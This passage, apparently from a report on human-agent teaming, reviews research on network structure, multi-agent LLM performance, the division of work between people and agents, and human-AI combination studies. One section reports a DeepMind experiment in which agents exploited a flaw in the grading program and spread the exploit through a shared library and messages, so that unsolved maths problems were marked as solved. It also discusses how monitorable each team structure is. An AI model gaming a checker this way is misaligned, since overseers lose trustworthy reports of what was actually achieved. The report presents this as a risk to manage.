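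A group can get stuck in this game even when every player has sensibly picked the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours. Any remaining clash will stay until someone makes a move that looks wrong given their neighbours' colours.

In most sessions, Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the people with bots that followed fixed rules and had no language model. Each bot picked a random colour 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, and otherwise picked the colour that minimised clashes with its neighbours. The researchers placed the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, the positions with the fewest, or at random, which gave nine combinations of randomness and placement.

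Bots clearly helped only when they held the best-connected positions and made random choices 10% of the time. With these bots, 17 of 20 groups solved the game, compared with 20 of 30 groups of people alone, and the median time fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. The same bots at the edge of the network had no significant effect, and neither did bots in the centre that were never random or were random 30% of the time. The bots that were never random reduced clashes but made the remaining ones last longer, because their human neighbours also became less willing to experiment. The bots that were random 30% of the time made the whole network less stable.

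One striking result is less surprising when there are nine comparisons. If no bot had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value as low as the observed 0.015 is 1 − 0.985⁹, or about 13%. A fluke is less likely, however, because a single test across all the conditions also found a difference, and a further experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots gave similar solution times.

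The bots also changed how people behaved towards others who had no link to a bot. A well-connected agent can therefore influence members it never contacts, for better or worse. People liked their neighbours less as the bots became more random, even though the 10% bots helped them win.

An agent can also change who is connected to whom after the team starts work. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), bots intervened when people chose their partners in a contribution game. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, whereas it usually declines in such games.

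### Sharing agents or dividing them

When a team has several humans, someone must decide which of them can direct each agent. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012), Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli compared two arrangements, using 24 pairs of people who searched a simulated disaster site with 24 robots. Either each person controlled 12 of the robots, or both could control any robot their partner was not using. Sharing doubled the number of links between people and robots from 24 to 48.

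Whether pairs shared or divided the robots made no significant difference to how many victims they found. But people who shared the robots reported a lower workload, particularly less effort and frustration. The busier member of each sharing pair also reported a lower load than the busier member of a divided pair, while the average over the two members hardly changed. The stronger searcher in a sharing pair apparently took on more of the work. Pairs that shared robots also talked more. The robots hardly depended on one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams whose agents are interdependent.

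Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, gave teams of three people nine simulated vehicles of three types: scouts, rescue vehicles and armed vehicles. In functional teams, each person controlled all the vehicles of one type, while in divisional teams each person controlled one of each type. Someone had to scout every new contact before anyone could help or attack it, so functional teams always had to pass the work from one person to another.

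Functional teams were faster overall and did better when new contacts appeared at a steady rate. Divisional teams did better when contacts came in bursts, because a burst could overwhelm the one person with scouts in a functional team while the others had to wait. But divisional teams more often sent two vehicles to the same contact, an average of 16.65 times per session compared with 9.75 in functional teams. In a second experiment, tools that showed members more of what their teammates were doing reduced this duplication, improved performance and lowered workload.

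Both experiments predate language-model agents, but the same kind of duplication occurred in the early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, where a shared record of who was doing what also helped. A team with a divisional structure probably needs such a record more than it needs extra links.

A 2019 study linked to the US Air Force, by Walliser, de Visser, Wiese and Shaw, used "team structure" in a different sense, to mean whether people regarded their partner, human or machine, as a teammate or a tool. Treating the partner as a teammate improved how people felt and behaved, but not how well they performed. Performance did improve in a second experiment, in which people set goals and clarified roles with the partner before starting.

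### Structure in teams of agents

The most thorough comparison of structures for agents-only teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, its published version, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents never exchange messages, and a final step joins their outputs together.
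- Centralised agents form a hub around an orchestrator, which divides the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised agents form an all-to-all network and debate until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some peer links as well.

Many earlier comparisons gave each structure different instructions or amounts of computing power, which made it hard to tell what caused a difference in results. This study kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning to match a team's combined use. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks. The models were mostly from 2025 and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

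Teams performed anywhere from much better to much worse than a single agent. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
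| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Records of what the agents did explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings and a third could study its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work one part at a time and covered each part less fully. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The teams split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could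 already see the inventory, so only the crafting was worth assigning.

Small differences in the table mean little because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and structure. Averaged across all results, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

Structure had a more consistent effect on the amount of work. A single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, while independent teams took 11.4, or 58% more. Decentralised teams took 263% more turns than a single agent, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more, or 44.3 turns. The study sometimes describes these percentages as message overhead, but independent agents send no messages, so the 58% can only be extra turns. The hybrid teams' extra links brought no detectable improvement in success. They succeeded on 45.2% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams, a difference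 that is not statistically significant. They also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

The study used the agents' working records to estimate how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It reports this error amplification as 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the analysis took other measures of coordination into account, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance.

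The final step for independent teams only joined their outputs together, without voting, comparing answers or discarding bad ones. An experimenter who pools the work of a nominal group usually does more than that. The poor results for independent agents are therefore good evidence that somebody has to check the work, but only weak evidence that the agents need to talk to each other.

A single agent's performance best predicted whether a team would help. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on software and command-line tasks, where it gave the right answer in 94% of cases. On office tasks, however, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The researchers now present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure and do not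 claim that it is universal.

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) also held the model constant and varied the software around it. In large networks, agents coordinated successfully over 90% of the time with the best structure for the task and under 30% with a mismatched one. Some of a structure's apparent overhead came from how it was implemented. One arrangement, in which the agents interact through a simulated environment, took up to 62 times as long as a direct call to the model, but a minimal version of it avoided most of this delay. Percentages such as 285% and 515% may therefore reflect particular software as much as hubs and hybrids in general.

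*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) helps show what makes a structure suit a task. In this benchmark, each agent can message only its neighbours. It tested models available by May 2025 on five classic problems, in networks of 4 to 16 agents. Most models could get all the agents to agree on 0 or 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash elected a single leader every time. But the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 62% of colouring problems and 75% of problems in which agents had to pair off without conflicts. In tests with up to 100 agents, performance fell further as the networks grew.

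Agreement is probably easier because an agent can achieve it by copying its neighbours. In colouring, neighbours must choose different colours, and identical agents may all switch to the same colour at once because they reason in the same way. The colouring task resembles the game that people played with Shirado and Christakis's bots. It is easier in one respect, because the agents had enough colours to avoid getting stuck. But the agents had only four to six rounds of messages, whereas the people had five minutes of constant feedback, so the success rates are not comparable.

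Some systems now choose the links separately for each task or remove links that seem redundant. According to *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026), most of them start this search from scratch each time and use many tokens.

A link also doesn't guarantee that team members will share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were instructed to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that others needed, and other models were willing to cooperate but incompetent at it. Adding links would have fixed neither problem. Small incentives to share helped the models that withheld information, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of the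 incompetent ones.

### Links also spread bad habits

An experiment by Google DeepMind, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), shows that the connections agents use to share results can also spread cheating. A hundred agents worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics and shared their results in a common library. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw spread through the library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. Some were reluctant at first but joined in under competitive pressure. Later the exploit also spread through direct messages.

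The value of fast sharing depends on how well the shared work is checked. The library worked like the shared record in the Fermat project, except that the agents could fool the program that checked the entries.

Without the library and the direct messages, each agent would have had to find the flaw on its own. Removing a link can therefore protect a team as well as save effort. A bad habit probably does the most harm when it starts with a well-connected agent.

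Structure also determines how hard it is to watch for such habits. In the five-member hub, anyone who can read the central member's messages sees everything. The chain and the hierarchy each require watching two members, and the all-to-all network requires watching four, because any two unwatched members could talk in private. A library is also easy to monitor, as long as agents have no other way to share what they find.

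### When one member is slower

None of the agents-only studies included a member who takes minutes to reply, steps away or stops reading. Shirado and Christakis's experiment did not test the effect of a difference in speed either, because they set the bots to act every 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time in the game.

The delay a slow member causes depends on how many links separate the two members farthest apart. For tasks that involved the whole network, Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2D + 1 rounds of messages, where D is that number of links. That gives nine rounds in a chain of five and three in an all-to-all network. If every agent replies within 10 seconds, the chain needs 90 seconds and the all-to-all network 30. If one member is a designer who takes three minutes a round, and the others wait, the chain needs 27 minutes and the all-to-all network nine.

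Mixed teams should also do badly on strictly sequential work, and their loss may be larger, since each handover to a person takes longer. They should still need someone to check independent work. But independent teams may rank higher when a person does the final step. Having a designer compare four separate layouts and pick the best is a much better final step than only joining outputs together, although it takes the designer's time.

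Centralised teams have done well on financial analysis, but this depends on an orchestrator that can read everything it receives. When a person is at the centre, the main concern is Shaw's saturation. Suppose the drafting and review agents need six messages to settle a layout. If each message waits three minutes for the designer to pass it on, the exchange takes 18 minutes, compared with about one minute over a direct link. If the designer instead directs an agent orchestrator, the orchestrator can still check the agents' work, and the designer has only one link to attend to. CrafTeam's designers also settled on hierarchies.

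An all-to-all network is probably the hardest to add a person to. The agents can finish a debate before the designer has read the opening messages, so they must either wait or decide without the designer. The measured overheads won't apply to such a team at all, because they are calculated as if an agent's turn and a person's turn were equal.

Taking a person out of the flow of messages is also risky. Anthropic warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Letting the designer read the agents' messages without having to pass them on would avoid the delay, but it helps only if the designer reads them in time. A supervisor who checked DeepMind's agents once an hour could easily have seen 37 honest solutions at one check and 71 apparent successes at the next.

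## Which work should humans do, and which should agents do?

A hierarchical link shows who directs whom, but not what work each member does or which decisions each may make. Since 1951, engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines. Three approaches have been especially influential, and the second and third each grew partly out of objections to the one before.

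A data analysis shows how they differ. The railway wants to know which screen of its ticket machine makes people give up, so it gives the designer's team records of 10,000 sessions. The work has four parts: framing (choosing the question and defining its terms), coding (writing the program to analyse the records), checking (looking for mistakes) and deciding (choosing which screen to redesign).

### Whoever does it better

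In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of future air traffic control. It listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the time and five in which machines surpassed people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which in shortened form runs:

| Humans are better at | Machines are better at |
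|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
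| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. In the ticket-machine analysis, framing and deciding require judgement, so the designer does them. Coding is mostly deduction and routine, so an agent does it. They share the checking, with the agent rerunning the calculations and the designer looking for results that make no sense.

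Much of the left-hand column is now doubtful. Computers store and retrieve far more than people can remember, and agents have solved mathematical problems that defeated human experts. Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. The rule can still be used after such changes, because a designer can repeat the comparison with a newer model. But if an agent became better at all four parts, the rule would leave the designer with nothing to do, regardless of the railway's view.

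Other critics object to the comparison itself. It leaves out whether the remaining tasks make a tolerable job, and it gives no guidance when both sides do a task well or neither does. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that the rule rests on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. For example, a designer who writes the analysis program sees strange records along the way. If an agent writes it, the designer sees only the results and becomes worse at checking them, even though checking is still the designer's job.

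De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation (people automate a function when the machine performs it better) and that a simple theory shouldn't have to include every influence on a design. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a prediction of what people will automate, but it doesn't help much with forming a team, which requires a recommendation about what to automate.

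### Automation by degrees

Taken literally, the rule assigns each task entirely to either a person or a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked instead which functions to automate and to what extent. They shared the objection that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it.

Their model divides a function into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For decisions, they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes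 it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

In the ticket-machine analysis, an agent could write and run the program with little supervision, which is a high level of automation for the analysis stage. When checking records, it might exclude a damaged one only if the designer approves. For the decision, it might narrow twelve screens to three and let the designer choose. Framing has no obvious place in the model, because the first stage is acquiring information, and by then somebody must have decided what information to look for.

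The levels help settle who has the right to decide. For example, the review agent could have a power between only commenting on a layout and rejecting it outright, such as rejecting it unless the designer overrules the agent within an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing a level first by its effects on people, such as their workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. A team might therefore let an agent redraw a sketch freely but require approval before it changes anything on a working ticket machine.

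### What members need from each other

A level of automation describes how much the machine does, but not what the members need from each other while they work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) make this objection in *Coactive Design* to every method that divides a job into tasks and assigns them. Such a division overlooks the need for coordination. One member's task depends on how another member is doing theirs, and changing who does one task can disrupt several others.

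Their alternative starts from interdependence. A member is dependent when it lacks some knowledge, skill, ability or resource that an activity requires. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which members manage these dependencies. A dependency is "hard" if the work can't go ahead without help, and "soft" if the member could do the work alone but would do it better with help.

Managing one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, a designer who hands the coding to an agent needs a way to find out which assumptions are built into the program.

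Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 ticket-machine sessions ended without a payment. The agent reports that 30% of purchases failed and that the timetable screen performs worst. But in 1,800 of those sessions, people only wanted to look up a train. Excluding them, 1,200 of 8,200 sessions failed, or about 15%, and the timetable screen may be fine. The designer framed a sensible question and the agent wrote a correct program, but defining a failed purchase required information that came to light only during coding.

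Johnson and colleagues would design the team so that members are observable, predictable and directable. To be observable, the agent could show the designer a random sample of the sessions it counts as failures. To be predictable, it could always stop and ask when an unclear definition affects more than 5% of the records. To be directable, it could let the designer correct the definition and then rerun the later steps. The designer and agent would then do the framing and coding together, and each could check something the other would miss. The designer makes the decision after seeing whether another definition changes the ranking of the screens.

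The researchers used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge and came first among 26 teams from eight countries, each controlling a simulated disaster-response robot. Their win shows that the method can work under pressure, but a single competition can't separate the method's effect from the team's skill. The method also takes more effort than using a list, since someone has to trace the dependencies between tasks and build ways to handle them.

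The National Academies committee likewise concluded that forming a team takes more than matching tasks to strengths. It recommends some overlap in roles, at least for teams that must last and adapt, so that members can back each other up or take over when someone is absent. For example, a designer who still writes a little code can notice when the agent's program is wrong and carry on if the agent fails, even though this overlap looks wasteful under Fitts's rule.

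### Who can change the allocation?

With any of these approaches, the allocation may stay fixed or change during the work. In a fixed allocation, the roles stay as first assigned. For example, the agent always writes the code and the designer always makes the decisions. In a human-adjusted allocation, a person can reassign work along the way, for example by taking over the checking when a result looks odd. In a self-adjusting allocation, the system itself reassigns work. The agent might classify the clear sessions and pass those it classifies with low confidence to the designer.

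A fixed allocation is easy to understand, but it can't respond when a task turns out to be harder than expected. A person can change the allocation, but this solves the problem only if they notice it and judge the agent correctly. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 empirical studies with real people, published from 2007 to 2024, and several of them examine such judgements. In one, by Erlei and colleagues, people decided whether to delegate to a superior AI, and its performance on one task affected whether they trusted it with another.

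A self-adjusting system takes this burden off the person. In a study by Hemmer and colleagues, also in the review, an AI that passed some tasks to people improved their performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew it was delegating. But an agent that hands over work only when it is unsure will keep the cases where it is confidently wrong. Lai and colleagues partly addressed this problem with "conditional delegation", in which people and the AI establish in advance where its answers can be trusted, and a person handles everything else.

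Johnson and colleagues worked extensively on self-adjusting systems before turning to coactive design. They found it hard to identify what to adjust and when, and harder still to predict how a change would affect the rest of the system. Self-adjustment works best with a narrow trigger that a machine can measure, such as a fighter aircraft being about to hit the ground, when its collision-avoidance system can take over. A problem like an unclear definition of a failed purchase has no such trigger.

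### Are humans and AI better together?

Fitts's rule assumes that a sensible division of work will combine the strengths of humans and machines. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. From 5,126 papers, they selected 74 that measured the performance of a human alone, an AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments that gave 370 comparisons.

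To combine results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation pools both groups, and the full formula corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation higher than the baseline.

On average, the human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly too strict when the human and the AI perform about equally well, because the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be inflated by luck.

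The average includes both gains and losses. Human-AI combinations outperformed both humans and AI working alone when the humans were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended heavily on whether people knew when to follow it.

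In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds and judged whether hotel reviews were fake:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Tossing a coin whenever the human and the AI disagreed would give the average of their two scores, 77% for birds and 64% for reviews. People did better than the coin in both tasks. With birds, they could often tell which answer was right. With reviews, they overrode the AI too often, and following it every time would have given 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

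The type of task mattered too. Combinations performed worse in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and seemed to perform better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images (g = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks may be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks and about 10% from creation tasks.

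One likely reason is that creation is easier to divide than decision-making. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, both the human and the AI worked out a complete answer, and the human then picked one. Only three experiments assigned different subtasks to each in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps.

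These results are out of date as evidence of what AI can do. Most of the systems were not generative, and many only gave advice, so they would not count as agents in a team. The experiments also covered only tasks that a human and an AI could each do alone, which excludes the work people most need a team for.

### What generative AI has changed

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, and the system updates itself as new papers appear. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set.

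Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of human and AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than the one in the 2024 analysis, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Removing unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, it probably contains little evidence about the newest models.

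Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that a person works better with AI, but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone. Whether a study of AI assistance is evidence for human-agent teams therefore depends on which comparison it made.

Teams that divided the labour, for example by giving the human and the AI different subtasks, did better relative to the stronger party working alone. This is only weak support for the main suggestion of the 2024 analysis, because the p-value was 0.031 and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments in which the work was divided may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to divide.

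The agents that read the papers could also have made mistakes. A model from another developer checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made from the full text, and it found no errors in the extracted figures. The samples are small, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to turn a loss of this size into a gain.

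### Two people, or one person and an agent?

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, looked at a different choice, whether a person should work with another person or with an agent. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to human-human or human-agent pairs. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement.

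Human-agent pairs produced 50% more advertisements per person than human-human pairs. The reported totals imply that a human-agent pair submitted about 5.8 advertisements and a human-human pair about 7.7, so replacing one of the two people with an agent cut a pair's output by about a quarter. The experiment didn't test people working alone, so it can't show whether the agent added to the count or whether a person without a partner would also have made 5.8.

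Some of the extra output per person in human-agent pairs may also have come from not having to reach an agreement. In human-human pairs, both people had to confirm each submission, while in human-agent pairs the human could decide alone.

Human raters scored text from human-agent pairs 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human pairs, but scored their images 0.14 points lower. People working with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people working with another person. The agent did 58% of the text work, while a partner in a human pair does 50% on average by definition.

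People also adjusted the allocation as they worked. When they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around the praise. Praise between two humans had no significant effect of this kind. Ju and Aral think people were discovering what the agent could do and then delegating more to it. This kind of human-adjusted allocation depends on people being able to recognise good work.

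The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received almost five million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in click-through rate, cost per click or how long readers viewed the report. The data make a difference of more than about 6% in click-through rate unlikely. The better text probably helped a little, but not enough to show up in the overall comparison.

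### Producing options and judging them

The advertising experiment involved two kinds of work that are useful to separate when assigning roles. The generative role is to produce options, such as headlines, layouts or explanations for failed purchases. The reflective role is to judge them, which includes choosing criteria, finding faults and rejecting what isn't good enough. J. C. R. Licklider proposed a similar split in 1960, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* recounts. He wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses, determine criteria and evaluate, while computers did the routine work to prepare for decisions.

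Licklider's division of labor still gives people the reflective role, but agents can now easily do generative work such as forming hypotheses. Letting them do it reduces variety. In Ju and Aral's experiment, advertisements from human-agent pairs were more alike than those from human-human pairs, and people who delegated more of the writing tended to get better but more similar text.

Whether this matters depends on how many options the team needs. Suppose an agent's headlines average 5.0 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people's average 4.7 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent is the better choice for a single headline. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 headlines will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, which is 5.9 for the agent and 6.6 for the people. Ju and Aral measured how similar the wording was, not how much the quality varied,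 so this loss is only a possibility. The designer can reduce the risk by writing down a few ideas before asking the agent.

Giving the reflective role to an agent carries a different risk, because poor judgement can waste good options that the team already has. This may be why human-agent pairs produced worse images. Both kinds of pair had the same seven stock pictures and the same image generator, so the difference probably came more from how they requested and chose pictures than from what was available. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was poor at judging what catches the eye, and that people working with an agent had no partner to argue with about it. They did not test either explanation separately, and newer models may judge images better.

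An agent is a much safer judge when the criteria are explicit. It can check the size of every letter on a layout without tiring, but it may still approve a layout that meets every written rule and confuses a passenger in a hurry. Using the same model to produce and judge the work adds another risk, because the judge may miss the same problems the producer missed.

Keeping the reflective role for a human works only if the person performs it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a human who relies too heavily on an agent can be failing to keep to a supervisory role. For example, a designer who accepts all 40 layouts without opening them has given the agent both roles, even if the team assigned the reflective role to the designer.

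### Who decides, and who directs the work?

A team needs someone to organise the work and someone to make the final decision. The same member often does both, but doesn't have to. The designer could let an orchestrator assign tasks and combine the results while keeping the right to decide which screen to change.

There are good reasons to give a human the final decision. A person can answer for the result and may know things that nobody wrote down, such as the railway's promise to a group of blind passengers. But the 2024 meta-analysis found that when the AI alone did better than the human alone, adding a human, who nearly always made the final decision, made the result worse on average. That comparison usually counts every mistake equally, so a person who wrongly overrides an AI ten times but prevents one dangerous error would lower the measured accuracy and might still be worth having.

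Who decides should depend partly on who judges better and partly on how much harm a mistake would do. The designer might let the agent choose between two button colours and run a test with passengers. But the designer should keep the decision about any change that could prevent some passengers from buying a ticket, even if the agent is usually right.

In their review, Wang and colleagues distinguish two basic roles for agents. An implementer carries out tasks, mostly for one person, such as helping a doctor with a diagnosis. A coordinator supports a group by sharing information, settling conflicts and encouraging quieter members to contribute. The review also describes advisors, supervisors, innovators and learners, which specialise or combine these two roles. CrafTeam's designers similarly moved from generalist agents to specialists. The review includes relatively few studies of several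 agents working with one human, and most of these treat the agents as infrastructure rather than as separate members. The ticket-machine team is therefore one of the less studied types.

An agent needs more than task skills to coordinate well. In experiments that the National Academies committee describes, two people and a synthetic teammate controlled a simulated drone. The agent, which predated large language models, could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, so they had to ask for information, which slowed the work. The people also began to behave like the agent, and coordination across the team broke down. In the same research, a synthetic teammate that modelled good coordination subtly improved the team's behaviour.

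In an MIT experiment that Gombolay and colleagues published in 2015, a robot and two people assembled parts together. Either one of the people assigned all the tasks, that person chose some and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned them all. The teams were most efficient when the robot assigned every task, and people generally liked working that way. In later experiments, people were less aware of what their teammates were doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. The robot used a scheduling algorithm on a task with known steps, so the result applies better to dividing routine work than to choosing a research question.

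Agents can also direct other agents. In the Fermat project, one agent directed 999 helpers, but the goal was fixed and a program could check every proof. When the goal isn't fixed and no program can check the work, a human orchestrator can notice that the team is solving the wrong problem, although a human who assigns every task will have less time to think about the goal.

For the ticket-machine analysis, an agent could reasonably assign the coding, follow up on late results and decide which records to process first. The designer would define what counts as a failed purchase, read the sample of failures and choose the screen. If the agent found that 1,800 people had only wanted to look up a train, it should be able to stop the work and ask the designer to change the question.

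## What mix of humans and agents works, and how different should the agents be?

A team's composition includes both its ratio of humans to agents and how much its members differ. The ticket-machine team has one human and three agents. If a colleague took over from the research agent, the team would have two of each. If the designer instead switched the review agent to another company's model, or gave it different documents to read, the ratio would stay the same but the team would be more diverse.

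The ratio of humans to agents is hard to study by itself because replacing a person with an agent also changes the team's skills, its speed and who can talk to whom.

### Replacing people with agents

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, tested teams of three in every mix from all humans to all agents, with ten teams of each mix. The members ran a simulated city's emergency services, with one controlling the police vehicles, one the fire vehicles and one the hazardous-materials vehicles. Many incidents needed vehicles from several members, sometimes in a set order. Each team played five rounds of five minutes and scored up to 100 points for responding quickly and correctly.

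The agents-only teams scored highest. Both kinds of mixed team beat the humans-only teams, but teams with two agents did no better than teams with one. This may be because an incident counted as finished only when the last vehicle it needed arrived, so one slow person could hold up two fast agents.

McNeese and colleagues trained these agents over 200,000 runs of the simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The people had read some instructions and watched short videos, so each swap replaced a beginner with something close to an expert. The agents also had no language model and could not use the team's chat, so each swap left the remaining people with one fewer person to talk to. The result is good evidence that expert agents help with a task that needs little conversation, but not that a higher share of agents is better in itself.

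People did not feel that the mixed teams worked better. On a 100-point survey about the team's shared understanding, humans-only teams averaged 75 and both kinds of mixed team averaged about 43. (The abstract gives the drop as 58%, but 43 is about 58% of 75, so the drop is about 42%.) Some questions, such as whether teammates listened well, made little sense for a teammate that couldn't chat.

A skilled agent can also make a team worse, at least for a while. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, had teams of two collect ingredients for a recipe in a Nintendo game. Two teams shared the screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six of the twelve rounds, the game's built-in player, which also had no language model, replaced one member of some teams. Playing alone, it collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only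 3% of people did better.

Yet teams with the built-in agent collected 8% fewer ingredients in the next round than teams that kept both members, according to *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut. The gap was half as large for the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, teams with the agent collected about three fewer ingredients. Teams of highly skilled players did slightly better with the agent than before.

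Some of the loss came from the people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that people trusted the team less and made less effort. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that they also became worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often.

The 8% figure compares teams that got an agent with teams that had no change, so it mixes the effect of an agent with the effect of any newcomer. The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists record their plans in advance, includes a group in which a new human replaced a member, which would separate the two effects. When the interviewer raised this objection, Kogut replied that all-human teams on the same screen also performed worse when an agent joined the team beside them, and he described this spillover as unique to agents. That is some evidence that the agent mattered,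 but it doesn't show how much of the 8% was due to unfamiliarity. The rounds lasted only a minute each, so people adjusted quickly.

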